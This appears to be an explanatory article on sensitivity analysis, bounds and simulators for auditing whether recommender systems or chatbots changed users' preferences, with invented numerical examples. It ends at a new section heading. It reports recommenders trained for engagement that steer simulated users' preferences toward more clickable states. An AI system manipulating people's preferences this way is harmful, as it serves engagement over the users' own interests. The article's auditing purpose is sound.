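# Sensitivity analysis and bounds for judging whether AI systems changed people's preferences

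## What does it take to say that an AI system changed someone's preferences?

Recommender systems choose which videos, articles and products people see, and chatbots answer people's questions and sometimes argue with them. Both can change what their users want. How much they do is a causal question, and the usual evidence is a statistical model fitted to records of past use, where nobody assigned exposure at random. Sensitivity analysis estimates how far a result from such data would move if its assumptions were wrong. Bounds are the lowest and highest values that remain possible when an analyst drops some of those assumptions. Epidemiologists, statisticians and economists developed most of these methods for other questions, such as whether smoking causes cancer.

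In an invented case, a video service's recommender picks ten news clips a day for each user. The share of users who prefer sensational coverage of an event to sober coverage rises from 30 percent in January to 42 percent in June. During the same months, an election campaign is under way and rival media grow more lurid. An assessor must say whether the recommender caused the change.

### From logs to a verdict

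The assessor cannot look up the 30 or the 42 percent, because nobody observes a preference directly. In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe the general problem with three ingredients: an internal state of the user, a rule for how the system's outputs change that state, and a rule for how the state produces behaviour. In their toy example, a viewer's attention span halves at each step and then increases by the quality of the latest video, while watch time equals attention span multiplied by quality. An observer who has only the watch times must infer the attention span from them.

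In the video case, the hidden quantity is the *preference state*, which is what a person wants at a given time. The *preference dynamics model* is the rule for how this state changes with what the system shows, and the *choice model* is the rule linking it to observed behaviour. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) combines these into a full procedure for estimating how a recommender would change its users' preferences.

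The procedure starts from logs of slates (the lists of items that the recommender offered) and of the item that each user picked. Clicks alone are a poor guide to preferences. A user who is indifferent between the two kinds of coverage, and clicks at random, will pick sensational clips half the time from a slate that is half sensational and 90 percent of the time from a slate with nine sensational clips in ten. The clicks change a great deal and the preference not at all. The choice model has to separate the two. Carroll and colleagues assume a conditional logit, a standard model in economics:

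$$P(x \mid s, u) \propto P(s = x)\, e^{\beta\, x^{T} u}$$

Here $x$ describes an item, $u$ is the user's preference state, and $x^{T}u$ is the value of the item to the user. The term $P(s=x)$ is the share of the slate that such items take up, and $\beta$ measures how consistently the user picks what they value.

For the preference dynamics model, Carroll and colleagues train a neural network that takes a user's history of slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preference state. The choice model uses that distribution to predict the next click, and training adjusts the network so that the predicted clicks match the real ones. The training data doesn't include users' true preferences, so errors in the choice model lead to errors in the inferred preferences.

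The trained model then serves as a simulator. At each step, it samples a user's preference state, the policy under study (the rule a recommender uses to pick slates) produces a slate, and the choice model samples a click. The simulated step is added to the history, and the cycle repeats. The assessor runs this for the service's own recommender and again for a *baseline*, the preference path used for comparison. Carroll and colleagues offer two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences, held fixed. The other is the path preferences would follow under a recommender that picks at random, which they call natural preference shifts.

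Last comes a measure of the distance between the two paths. Theirs is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{T} u_t^{\pi} - x_t^{T} u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the item that the user picked under policy $\pi$, $u_t^{\pi}$ the preferences that the user developed under that policy, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ the baseline preferences. If a user now values a sensational clip at 0.9 and would have valued it at 0.4 under the baseline, that clip adds 0.5 to the total. Other distances would do as well, and for the video service a plain difference in percentages is easier to read. Suppose that the simulation with random recommendations ends at 35 percent in June. The *induced shift*, the difference between preferences under the system and preferences under the baseline, is then 7 percentage points.

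To reach a verdict, the assessor compares the 7 points with a threshold, say 5 points. Carroll and colleagues don't set a threshold; they propose only that policies with large departures from the baseline deserve further investigation. Crossing a threshold would not amount to manipulation either, partly because a shift in people's preferences can also change their opinion of that shift. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a fictional user, Bob, rates exposure to conspiracy content at minus 100 before the AI system has influenced him and at plus 100 afterwards.

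### Half of the comparison is always missing

The induced shift is a causal contrast. For each user it sets the preferences that follow from one policy against the preferences that the same person would have had, over the same months, under another:

$$\text{induced shift} = \mathbb{E}\left[u_T^{\pi}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[u_T^{\text{baseline}}\right]$$

In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, the economist Charles Manski (1992) observed that data on treatment effects are inherently censored, because each person experiences only one of the treatments being compared. The same is true of people who use a recommender system. Assessing its effect on their preferences is harder than assessing the effect of job training on wages, because wages after training are recorded for the people who trained, whereas preferences under the recommender must be inferred from clicks.

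Comparing people's later preferences with their initial ones does not isolate the recommender's effect, even though the January baseline actually occurred. The comparison attributes all 12 points of the rise from 30 to 42 percent to the recommender, including any part caused by the election. The random-recommender baseline removes the election's share if the model gives the campaign the right influence in both simulations. However, Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that random slates only approximate their ideal baseline, a person with access to all content and the capacity to process it.

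### Four ways for the estimate to be wrong

The 7-point figure may be wrong because the assessor had too little data, did not observe a confounder, misspecified the model, or extrapolated to a policy that the logs do not contain. Adding more users helps only with the first problem. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

The familiar problem is too little data. Suppose a service randomly turns its recommender on for 100 users and off for another 100, then finds that 42 percent of one group and 35 percent of the other prefer sensational news. The 95 percent margin of error around the 7-point difference is about 13 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The margin falls to 1.3 points with 20,000 users and to about a tenth of a point with two million.

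An *unobserved confounder* is an unrecorded factor that affects both what people see and how their preferences change. Suppose that half of the users are anxious about the election and that the recommender has no effect. Sixty percent of the anxious users come to prefer sensational news, compared with 20 percent of the calm users. Anxious users also search for more news, so 80 percent of them end up with heavy exposure, compared with 20 percent of calm users. The share who prefer sensational news is then 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52 percent among heavily exposed users and 28 percent among lightly exposed users. The comparison gives an effect of 24 points, although the true effect is zero. With 20,000 users, the margin of error is 1.3 points, and adding more users would shrink that margin without correcting the estimate. *An exact adaptive test with superior design sensitivity in an observational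 study* (2012), a paper on treatments for ovarian cancer, makes the same point about medical records, noting that biases from nonrandom treatment generally do not shrink as the sample grows and that large studies are in a sense more susceptible to them.

Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) show in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* that ordinary engineering can introduce confounding into a recommender, even though the service knows every input that went into a slate and should in principle be immune. In their example, a team first personalises recommendations with one group of user features. On Day 2 it adds a second group, decides that the gain doesn't justify keeping it, and goes back to the first. But it trains the simpler model on the Day 2 log, in which the discarded features still drove the recommendations, so those features are now a confounder.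 In a simulation with 400,000 samples, the model picked the wrong items in some contexts on Day 3 and the click rate fell. The problem vanished on Day 4, when the training log came from a policy that had ignored those features. In an A/B test whose two arms train on a shared log, the problem lasts as long as the test does.

Even complete records of the system's inputs would explain only the slate of items it showed, not why a person opened the app more often in May, and an outside assessor may receive only some of those records. *Debiasing Recommendation by Learning Identifiable Latent Confounders* (2023) gives users' socio-economic status as an example of a confounder on which platforms seldom have complete data. It shows that the Deconfounder, a widely used correction, cannot consistently recover users' preferences when such a confounder is present.

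*Misspecification* means that the true process lies outside the family of models that the analyst is fitting. Suppose that the analyst now records everything relevant, and that a third of users see no sensational clips a day, a third see four and a third see eight. Four clips have no effect on preferences and eight shift them by 12 points, but the analyst fits a straight line. The best-fitting line assigns a shift of 4 points to the users who saw four clips, and adding more users does not correct this. The analyst can at least detect the error by comparing the line with the average among the four-clip users.

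When a model extrapolates beyond the logs, its errors can't be detected from the logs. Suppose the logs cover users who saw zero to eight sensational clips, and each clip shifted their preferences by half a point. The service now plans an autoplay feature that would show twenty. One model predicts that the effect levels off after eight clips, for a total of 4 points, and another predicts that it continues, for a total of 10. Both models fit every logged user equally well, but with a threshold of 5 points they lead to opposite verdicts. Manski calls such failure "inherently not detectable" and allows two ways forward: judge which model is more plausible, or collect data where the models disagree. Carroll and colleagues face this problem whenever they simulate a new policy, since its users will build up histories that were not in the network's training data. They are hopeful where the logs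 come from many diverse policies, and in their own simulation the model did predict the effect of random recommendations. An assessor can face the problem twice, because few services have ever recommended at random to everyone, so the baseline may be as far from the logs as the new feature is.

### A range instead of a number

We can sort these errors using Manski's distinction between statistical and identification problems. Statistical problems concern what an analyst can conclude from a finite sample, and identification problems concern what the analyst could conclude from an unlimited one. A quantity is *point identified* if the assumptions and the full distribution of the data allow only one value for it, and *partially identified* if they narrow it to a range. The *identified set* contains the values that remain possible.

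For example, suppose the video service asks its users which coverage they prefer, 80 percent reply, and 40 percent of those who reply prefer sensational coverage. They make up 32 percent of all users. The true share is therefore between 32 percent, if none of the users who didn't reply share that preference, and 52 percent, if all of them do. This range is the identified set, and surveying ten million users instead of a thousand would not narrow it.

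Unlike these bounds, a confidence interval expresses the uncertainty that comes from surveying a sample instead of the whole population. With only 1,000 users in the survey, the endpoints 32 and 52 are estimates, and a 95 percent margin around each widens the range to roughly 29 to 55. With ten million users, the margins nearly disappear, but the range from 32 to 52 remains. Reporting "40 percent, plus or minus 3" assumes that users who didn't reply resemble those who did. That assumption allows point identification, meaning a single value instead of a range, but no number of replies can test it. Manski advises starting with what the data establish alone and then adding assumptions one at a time, so that readers can see what each contributes.

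Sensitivity analysis allows for hidden confounding but limits how strong it can be. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2024) describes it as deriving bounds under assumptions about the strength of the unobserved confounding. A *sensitivity parameter*, often written Γ, represents that strength. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) illustrates Γ with smoking and a gene. Among people matched on everything recorded, a carrier of the gene may be up to Γ times as likely to be the smoker as a noncarrier. Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding.

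The idea carries over to the video service. Take two users with identical logs up to January, one anxious and one calm, of whom exactly one went on to heavy exposure. Γ caps how many times likelier it is to have been the anxious one. In the election example above the ratio is 16, because (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.2) = 16, so the hidden factor that produced 24 spurious points was an extremely strong one. For each value of Γ the assessor computes a range for the induced shift. Invented results might look like this:

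| Γ | Range for the induced shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 1.1 | 5 to 9 |
| 1.5 | 0 to 14 |

The *breakdown value* is the smallest Γ at which a conclusion no longer holds, so conclusions drawn from the same dataset can have different breakdown values. Here, "the shift exceeds 5 points" fails at Γ = 1.1, while "the recommender pushed preferences towards sensational news" holds until Γ = 1.5. Reporting only the 7-point shift would hide how fragile the first conclusion is.

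Whether 1.5 is a lot cannot be judged from the number alone. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) shows this with cases in which the truth came out later. It uses a simpler measure of strength than Γ, which is how different the two groups' outcomes would have been without any treatment. A 1987 study found that pregnant women with a medium caffeine intake had 2.3 times the risk of a low-birthweight baby, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.2. Other differences between the women that raised the risk by a factor of only 1.1 would have cancelled this finding, as is typical of weak results. A later randomised trial of decaffeinated coffee found no effect.

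A high breakdown value is reassuring only if the study has already adjusted for the obvious confounders. In 1976 Ewan Cameron and the Nobel laureate Linus Pauling compared 100 terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C with 1,000 who did not. The first group lived about 160 days longer, with a confidence interval from 100 to 220. A hidden difference between the groups would have had to be worth 100 days of life to bring the lower end of that interval to zero, which sounds implausible, but randomised trials found no benefit. The comparison had not adjusted for the stage of the disease, and there was evidence that doctors had judged the vitamin patients terminal much earlier in their illness. A study of the video service would need to adjust for at least users' earlier viewing and interest in politics.

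### Where the methods come from

Sensitivity analysis began with the debate over smoking. In the 1950s, studies found far more lung cancer among smokers, and the statistician R. A. Fisher replied that a gene might cause both the habit and the disease. In *Smoking and lung cancer*, a review first published in 1959, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues (2009) considered how much more common such a gene would have to be among smokers to explain the difference. If smoking were harmless and the gene explained the whole difference, each group's death rate would be a weighted average of the carriers' rate and the noncarriers' rate. The ratio of smokers' to nonsmokers' death rates would be largest if noncarriers never developed the disease, and it would then equal the share of smokers who carried the gene divided by the share of nonsmokers who did. A ninefold excess of lung cancer therefore requires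 a gene at least nine times as common among smokers, and no one had found or suggested such a gene.

The gene would also have to multiply the risk of cancer at least ninefold. Leppälä (2023) notes in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* that this companion result is usually credited to Cornfield as well, though others proved it. The argument has held up against both better data and better genetics. In a study of 36,975 matched pairs of men, exactly one man died of lung cancer in 122 pairs, and he was the smoker in 110 of them, which gives a ratio of 110 to 12, or 9.17. Zhang and Small calculate that even at the lower end of the confidence interval, the gene would need to be five times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. Geneticists later found variants on chromosome 15 that affect both smoking and lung cancer, much as Fisher had guessed, but their odds ratio for cancer at a fixed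 level of smoking is 1.7, far too small to account for the excess.

Cornfield's argument gave a single threshold that a rival explanation must meet. Rubin and Rosenbaum (2012), in *Assessing Sensitivity to an Unobserved Binary Covariate in an Observational Study*, a paper that dates from 1983, turned the idea into a method for finding the range of plausible causal conclusions under different assumptions about a hidden two-valued factor. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) traces the later models from Paul Rosenbaum's 1987 work through Zhiqiang Tan's 2006 work to a large recent literature.

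Economists arrived at ranges differently. *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (Manski, 1990) starts from how little the data establish when the analyst assumes almost nothing about who received the treatment, rather than from a particular hidden cause. The mathematics is simple enough that Manski later wondered why the idea had taken so long to appear. One of his explanations was a "historical fixation of social scientists on point identification". Researchers wanted one number, and the conventional wisdom held that bounds were hard to estimate and uninformative.

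Research on recommenders took up changing preferences much later. Dean and colleagues point out that many standard systems still represent a viewer's tastes as fixed. Carroll and colleagues list three earlier ways of estimating a recommender's influence: analysing a static dataset, simulating users with handwritten dynamics, and intervening on real users. Their 2022 method replaced the handwritten dynamics with learned ones. This made the simulations responsive to real data, but it also made the conclusions depend on any errors in the learned model.

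Sensitivity analysis is already used to build recommenders. *PUID* (2026) describes a method called Robust Deconfounder, which bounds the influence of hidden confounders on exposure and trains a recommender to perform well anywhere within that bound. *PUID* argues that one bound for every user and item is too crude, because sparse user profiles leave more unrecorded than full ones. The same objection would apply to an assessor who used a single Γ for a whole population. But Robust Deconfounder is meant to improve recommendations, not to judge how they have affected people, and no published study seems to have computed such bounds for a learned preference dynamics model.

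## How far can a learned preference model mislead the assessor?

Until someone computes such bounds, the most direct evidence comes from artificial users. Researchers program these users' preferences, so they know how far a recommender shifted them and can check a learned model's estimate against the true shift. In a test by Carroll and colleagues, the estimate for one recommender was only about two-fifths of the true shift, although the model correctly ranked that recommender as worse than another.

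### Artificial users with known preferences

In the experiment, preferences and items are both directions on a circle. An item is worth 1 to a user if it points the same way as the user's preference, 0 if it is at a right angle, and −1 if it points the opposite way. Users start with preferences scattered around 130 degrees. After each slate, they adjust their expectations of future slates and tend to adopt preferences that the expected items would satisfy. This rule is adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.

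The experiment also gives recommenders an incentive to manipulate users. Users are most consistent in choosing what they value when their preferences lie near 270 degrees, and consistent users yield more engagement, so a recommender can increase engagement by moving preferences there. Under random recommendations, most users' preferences drift towards 80 degrees instead.

Carroll and colleagues generated 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each, trained their network on 7,500 and kept 2,500 for validation. The network was a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and its training data contained only slates and choices. It was given the correct choice model, including how consistently users choose at each point on the circle, but had to learn from the data how preferences change. On the validation trajectories, it predicted users' next preferences almost as well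 as an exact calculation that used the true rule.

Carroll and colleagues then trained recommenders by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward. They rewarded one recommender only for engagement, and another also for the value of each chosen item under the user's initial preferences and under the preferences that random recommendations would have produced. The added terms in effect penalize shifting preferences away from either baseline.

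### The right order but the wrong size

The shift measure D is the chosen items' total value under induced preferences minus their total value under baseline preferences, and over ten steps it cannot exceed 20. Carroll and colleagues publish both totals, averaged over 1,000 trajectories, but not the difference, so the values of D here are calculated from their figures. With random recommendations as the baseline, the true D of the engagement-only recommender is 7.49 − (−1.09) = 8.58. The learned model estimates the two totals as 5.58 and 2.05, so its estimate of D is 3.53, or 41 percent of the true value.

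A real service would seldom train a new recommender on live users, because a bad policy could harm them while it learned. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained both kinds of recommender on users that the learned model simulated. The four cases compare as follows:

| Reward | Trained on | True D | Estimated D | Estimate as share of truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | Artificial users | 8.58 | 3.53 | 41% |
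| Engagement only | Learned model | 8.23 | 5.01 | 61% |
| With penalty | Learned model | 1.05 | 1.37 | 130% |
| With penalty | Artificial users | 0.71 | 1.54 | 217% |

The model always ranks the engagement-only recommenders above the penalised ones, which is correct. But two recommenders that shift preferences by nearly the same amount could still get opposite verdicts. Suppose an assessor flags every recommender with an estimated D above 5, a limit invented for this example. The recommender with a true D of 8.58 would pass because its estimate is 3.53, while the one with a true D of 8.23 would fail because its estimate is 0.01 above the limit.

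Scaling up all the estimates would not fix this, because the model underestimates the large shifts and overestimates the small ones. Simulating more users would not help either, because the standard errors are below 0.1, so almost none of the 5-point gap between 8.58 and 3.53 is noise.

A ranking depends only on which score is larger, so it can stay correct despite errors like these. Any error that compresses the scale without reordering the scores leaves the ranking unchanged but can still move a score across a threshold. The ranking may be enough for a company choosing between two candidate recommenders, but an assessor who must say whether a deployed system shifted preferences by more than a permitted amount needs to know the size of the shift.

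Even the ranking holds only when the differences are large. On D, the model reverses the order of the two engagement-only recommenders and that of the two penalised ones. The true differences within these pairs are only 0.35 and 0.34, so the reversals would do little harm in practice. Comparing scores from different sources can cause a more serious error. Carroll and colleagues also trained a myopic recommender, which maximises only the engagement of the next step and has a true D of 3.70. An assessor who had measured that shift in an experiment, but had only the learned model's estimate of 3.53 for the long-term recommender, would conclude that the long-term recommender was slightly safer, when it actually shifts preferences more than twice as much.

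Most of the missing shift comes from error in the baseline estimate. The model understates engagement by 1.91 and overstates by 3.14 how much users with baseline preferences would have valued the same items. With initial preferences as the baseline, the estimates for the two engagement-only recommenders rise to 57 and 95 percent of the true shift. That baseline would not give the assessor of the video service a better answer, though, because it would attribute the election's effect on preferences to the recommender.

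The training data probably explains part of the error. In half of the trajectories, the logging policy picked a slate at random from a fixed set at every step. In the other half, it showed an even mix of all content four-fifths of the time. Such logs would almost never contain long runs of slates that all push the same way, but a recommender that steers users toward 270 degrees would presumably produce them. The logs covered the random baseline better than those of most real services would, because that baseline shows the even mix, which made up about 40 percent of all logged steps.

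### Why good predictions of clicks are not enough

An assessor of a real service cannot check the model's estimates against users' true preferences, and can only test whether the model predicts clicks it has not seen. Carroll and colleagues suggest that accurate predictions can give some confidence in the estimated shifts. That confidence is limited, because in their own results the network that recovered 41 percent of a shift came close to the best possible score on held-out data.

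One reason is that different preferences can produce the same clicks. Suppose new users see a slate with equal numbers of sensational and sober clips, and 60 percent click on a sensational one. Perhaps every user has a mild taste for sensational coverage and picks it 60 percent of the time. Or perhaps 62.5 percent of users have a strong taste for it and pick it 90 percent of the time, while the others pick it 10 percent of the time. Both accounts predict the first click equally well, but the share of users who prefer sensational coverage is 100 percent in the first account and 62.5 percent in the second.

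More varied slates can separate the two accounts. If nine clips in ten were sensational, the conditional logit would predict 93 percent sensational clicks from users with uniformly mild tastes and 80 percent from users with divided tastes. Repeated clicks by the same person would also help, as long as that person's preferences stayed the same between clicks. A service that always shows similar slates to users whose tastes are changing provides neither kind of evidence.

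Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the correct belief about a user's preferences might be unidentifiable for this reason. This caused no trouble in their experiment, which they credit to the network's output being a mixture of bell-shaped curves around the circle. That form suited the artificial users, but for real users it would be another assumption that may not be possible to confirm from clicks alone.

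Prediction tests also measure accuracy only one step ahead. Suppose that a recommender raises the share of users who prefer sensational coverage by 0.3 percentage points a week, but the learned model estimates the weekly rise at 0.1. Its forecast for next week is off by 0.2 points, which hardly affects its accuracy on clicks. The real clicks from that week then correct the starting point for the next forecast. A 26-week simulation has no real clicks to correct it, so the errors accumulate. The model predicts a total shift of 2.6 points when the true shift is 7.8, and an assessor using a threshold of 5 points would wrongly conclude that the shift was below it.

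Carroll and colleagues also tested a wrong choice model by giving the network incorrect values for how consistently users choose at different points on the circle. Its preference predictions stayed close to those of the exact calculation, but worsened as the values moved further from the truth. Errors in predicting choices grew too, so an assessor could use them as a warning and try other choice models. However, they changed only the consistency values and kept the conditional logit, which was correct. They also measured the predictions of preferences and choices rather than D. And the warning works only if the wrong choice model predicts clicks worse than the right one, which it may not.

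The results were somewhat weaker on the task most like the assessor's, which is to estimate what existing users would prefer now if their recommendations had been random from the start. Carroll and colleagues use one network to infer each user's initial preferences from later behaviour, and a second to simulate how those preferences would have developed under random recommendations. They attribute the weaker results to errors in the inferred initial preferences and to the change of policy.

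The procedure also keeps only the user's initial preferences and discards the rest of their state of mind. Two viewers with the same taste in January would start the simulation in the same state, even if one was anxious about the election and the other was calm.

### Scoring manipulation without true preferences

*Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) introduces Mirror, a benchmark that scores how far recommendation algorithms manipulate simulated users. In two of its four experiments, these users follow rules that the researchers wrote. In the other two, they are neural networks trained on real logs, from a search engine dataset in one experiment and a games company in the other.

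Mirror begins by showing each simulated user every document on its own and recording the probability of a click. These probabilities count as the user's initial preferences, and the documents with the highest ones count as favourites. After training an algorithm and letting it recommend to the same users, Mirror computes two quantities for each list. One is the click-through rate $C$, the share of displayed documents that users click. The other is $F$, the share of those clicks that go to favourites. The Manipulation Score compares both with their values on a reference list in which documents appear in order of initial preference:

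$$\text{ManiScore} = \exp\left(\max\left\{\frac{F_{\text{ref}} - F}{F_{\text{ref}} + F},\, 0\right\} + \max\left\{\frac{C - C_{\text{ref}}}{C + C_{\text{ref}}},\, 0\right\}\right)$$

A score of 1 means no manipulation. The score rises when users click more, and when fewer of their clicks go to documents they favoured at the start. In the search experiment, the reference strategy had a click-through rate of 19.6 percent, with 83.8 percent of clicks on favourites. A strategy that searched for the ordering with the most clicks scored 1.38. It raised the click-through rate to 23.2 percent, but 55 percent of clicks went to favourites. Three trained algorithms scored between 1.12 and 1.15.

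Zhu and colleagues state two assumptions behind these scores. The first is that behaviour truly reflects a user's preferences at that moment. Under this assumption, even an indifferent user's preferences change whenever the mix of clips in the slate does. Carroll and colleagues need a choice model to avoid that conclusion. The second is that a recommender is manipulative if preferences change while people use it and the change brings in revenue, whatever the designers intended. If an election made viewers of the video service keener on sensational clips, and they clicked more as a result, the service could meet this definition without having caused the change in preferences.

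The formula also makes absolute verdicts harder, because each of its two terms counts departures in one direction only. An algorithm that lowered the favourites' share on half of its lists and raised it equally on the other half would score above 1 on average, even though it had no overall tendency to lead users away from their favourites.

For recommendations over several rounds, Mirror has a second measure, Preference Shift, which compares a user's ranking of documents before and after. It runs from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for entirely different ones. On the games data, a recommender trained to maximise clicks produced a shift of 0.77, while one that always followed users' initial preferences produced 0.65. Since most of the shift appears even with the second recommender, a score of 0.77 alone is weak evidence of manipulation.

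Only the user's list of past clicks changes between rounds of that experiment. The network uses this list to predict the next click, so Preference Shift measures how far its predictions move as simulated clicks lengthen the list. A network that relied heavily on recent clicks would produce a high score even if no real person's tastes would have changed. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the search experiment that "real users can also be heavily manipulated by the recommendation strategy". Although the logs came from real people, the networks generated every click used to compute the scores. These people's true preferences are unknown, unlike those of Carroll and colleagues' artificial users, so nobody can tell whether a score is 41 percent or 217 percent of the real effect.

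### Simulated users against real people

Researchers have recently begun to test user simulators against real people. They cannot observe people's preferences directly either, but they can check whether simulated users act and change their opinions as real people do.

The closest parallel to the comparison of true and estimated D comes from online shopping. A large Asian e-commerce platform compared two recommendation policies on real shoppers in a controlled experiment. In *UserArena*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the same two policies on simulated shoppers and checked how closely each simulator reproduced the real effect. Their own simulator came closest.

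Zhao and colleagues also distinguish two tests of a simulator. In replay, the simulator receives a real shopper's session up to some point and predicts the next action. In rollout, its own earlier actions determine what comes next, as they do in any simulation of a new policy. Only rollout tests the simulator the way an assessor would use it, because replay is equivalent to predicting held-out clicks.

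The size of a simulator's error matters a lot near a threshold. Suppose the video service's simulator estimates a shift of 3.5 percentage points, and the limit is 5. If the simulator recovers 80 percent of real effects, an invented figure, the true shift is about 4.4 points, which is under the limit. If it recovers only 41 percent, as in the worst case with artificial users, the true shift is about 8.5 points, which is above the limit. A percentage measured on an artificial circle may not hold for news clips, so the service would need its own experiment to learn how much its simulator recovers.

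Some validation tests cannot detect this error at all. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) use language models to simulate users with daily schedules, moods and budgets. They validate the simulator by computing the rank correlation between simulated and actual engagement, which measures whether the two lists come in the same order. A simulator that halved every effect would still score a perfect 1. Rank correlation suits their purpose, which is to choose good settings for a recommender, but it does not test whether a simulated effect has the right size.

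Tests of persuasion come closer to preference change. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed it. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight language models on 3,016 pairs of replies, where one reply in each pair had changed the poster's view and the other had not. The models played the poster and judged each reply. They were wrong about 41 to 46 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

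The models also erred in different directions. Half of the replies had persuaded the poster, but the published error rates imply that GLM-4.7 accepted 32.5 percent of them and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite about 80 percent. An assessor could therefore reach very different conclusions about a chatbot depending on which model simulated its users. MiniMax-M2.5 accepted the correct share, 50 percent, but still misjudged 43.5 percent of the replies. Matching the average effect is thus weak evidence that a simulator represents how people respond to particular messages.

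Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, compared individual people with simulations of them. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, such as a universal basic income, before and after showing them three Reddit comments on each. Six language models then simulated every participant, using that person's initial view and personal details. GPT-5-Mini's average final view was only 0.01 points from the participants' average on a five-point scale, but its typical error for an individual was 0.82 points.

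In all six models, simulated views changed more often than people's views did, and in smaller steps. An assessor who relied on these models would tend to overstate how many people a system influenced and understate how strongly it influenced those who did change. The models did much worse when they also had to predict the initial views. In a long simulation, every round after the first starts from views the model produced, so Pohl and colleagues warn that errors may compound. They call this simulation drift, though their experiment covered only one round.

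These findings also cast doubt on rankings. Pohl and colleagues asked people and models to rank the comments by how convincing they were, and the two sets of rankings were practically unrelated. Chen and colleagues found that replies with more new content were more likely to persuade people and less likely to persuade the models. A simulator with this error could put a recommender that favours novel arguments and one that favours familiar arguments in the wrong order. The ranking in Carroll and colleagues' experiment stayed correct because the network had learned roughly how its users responded to different items. An assessor would have to show that a model had learned this about real users before trusting its ranking.

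A simulator used to assess a chatbot must also hold a conversation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, asked 451 people to play airline and shop customers in 165 customer-service tasks, and compared them with 31 language-model simulators. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of similarity to human behaviour and judgment, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. The simulated customers cooperated too readily, volunteered information early and seldom objected when the service agent made a mistake. Simulators like these might also accept a chatbot's suggestions too easily, although Zhou and colleagues did not measure persuasion. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also finds a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding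 and writing tasks.

In a simulator, how much people use a service can also affect what they appear to like. Designers often give a simulated user one trait for activity, which should affect only how long the user browses, and others for taste. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) shows that the activity trait also alters the simulated tastes, which distorts evaluations based on user satisfaction. In a study of the video service, heavy users might appear to have different preferences only because the simulator had them browse for longer.

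Newer language models may narrow these gaps, but general ability poorly predicts which ones will. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were not reliably better simulators. In Pohl and colleagues' study, larger models within a family usually made smaller individual errors, but the lightweight Gemini-3-Flash-Preview did better than GPT-5.2.

One easy check is to repeat the assessment with several simulators and report the spread of estimates. *SimRec* (2026) describes a recommender that learns from simulated users, and reports that replacing one language model with another as the simulator lowered the rate at which the top recommendation was correct by 1.66 percentage points. The spread does not replace an identified set, because the simulators may share errors. Chen and colleagues found that the language models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed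 with people, so a narrow range of simulated shifts could still exclude the true one.

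## What if the assumed link between preferences and choices is wrong?

Carroll and colleagues gave their network the correct choice model, but nobody knows the correct one for real users. The difficulty begins even if the conditional logit has the right form. For a slate with equal numbers of sensational and sober clips, it reduces to

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta v}}, \qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta v$$

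Here $p$ is the probability that the user picks a sensational clip, $v$ is how much more they value it than a sober one, and $\beta$ is again the user's consistency. The choices reveal only the log-odds, on the left of the second equation. A user with a strong preference who chooses erratically therefore looks the same as a user with a mild preference who chooses steadily. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example in which doubling the noise in people's comparisons is equivalent to halving every difference in value, and either change lowers the probability of choosing the preferred option from 90 to 75 percent. As Heiss points out, analysts have to fix the scale of value by convention, often by setting $\beta$ to 1.

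### Stronger preferences or steadier choices

Suppose, in an invented example, that a user's probability of picking a sensational clip rises from 0.60 to 0.75 over the spring. The log-odds rise from 0.405 to 1.099. If $\beta$ was 1 throughout, the preference grew by 0.693. But the same clicks fit a user whose preference never moved and who now acts on it 2.71 times as consistently. Let $k$ be the value of $\beta$ after exposure divided by its value before, and keep the earlier value at 1. Then

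$$\text{shift} = \frac{1.099}{k} - 0.405$$

| Limits on k | Range for the shift |
|---|---|
| exactly 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 to 1.25 | 0.47 to 0.97 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 0.14 to 1.79 |
| 0.25 to 4 | −0.13 to 3.99 |

These ranges are identified sets, so more clicks would not narrow them. The breakdown value is $k$ = 2.71 for the claim that the preference grew, and much lower, $k$ = 1.21, for the claim that it grew by more than 0.5.

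In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, $\beta$ was 1 for users whose preferences pointed to 80 degrees and 4 for those at 270 degrees, so a user who moved from 80 to 270 degrees would have a $k$ of 4. A real recommender trained for engagement could have the same incentive to raise $\beta$, though these numbers are not evidence about real people. If it did raise $\beta$, an assessor who held $\beta$ constant would misjudge exactly the cases that look suspicious.

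Some changes have no breakdown value. If the probability had risen from 0.40 to 0.60, the log-odds would have changed sign, and no positive $k$ can cause that. Under the logit model, the user must have switched from preferring sober clips to preferring sensational ones. Given enough choices from each user, an assessor who only counts users on each side of 50 percent can therefore ignore $\beta$. But the count misses everyone who, like the user above, moved from a mild preference to a strong one.

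### Why consistency might change

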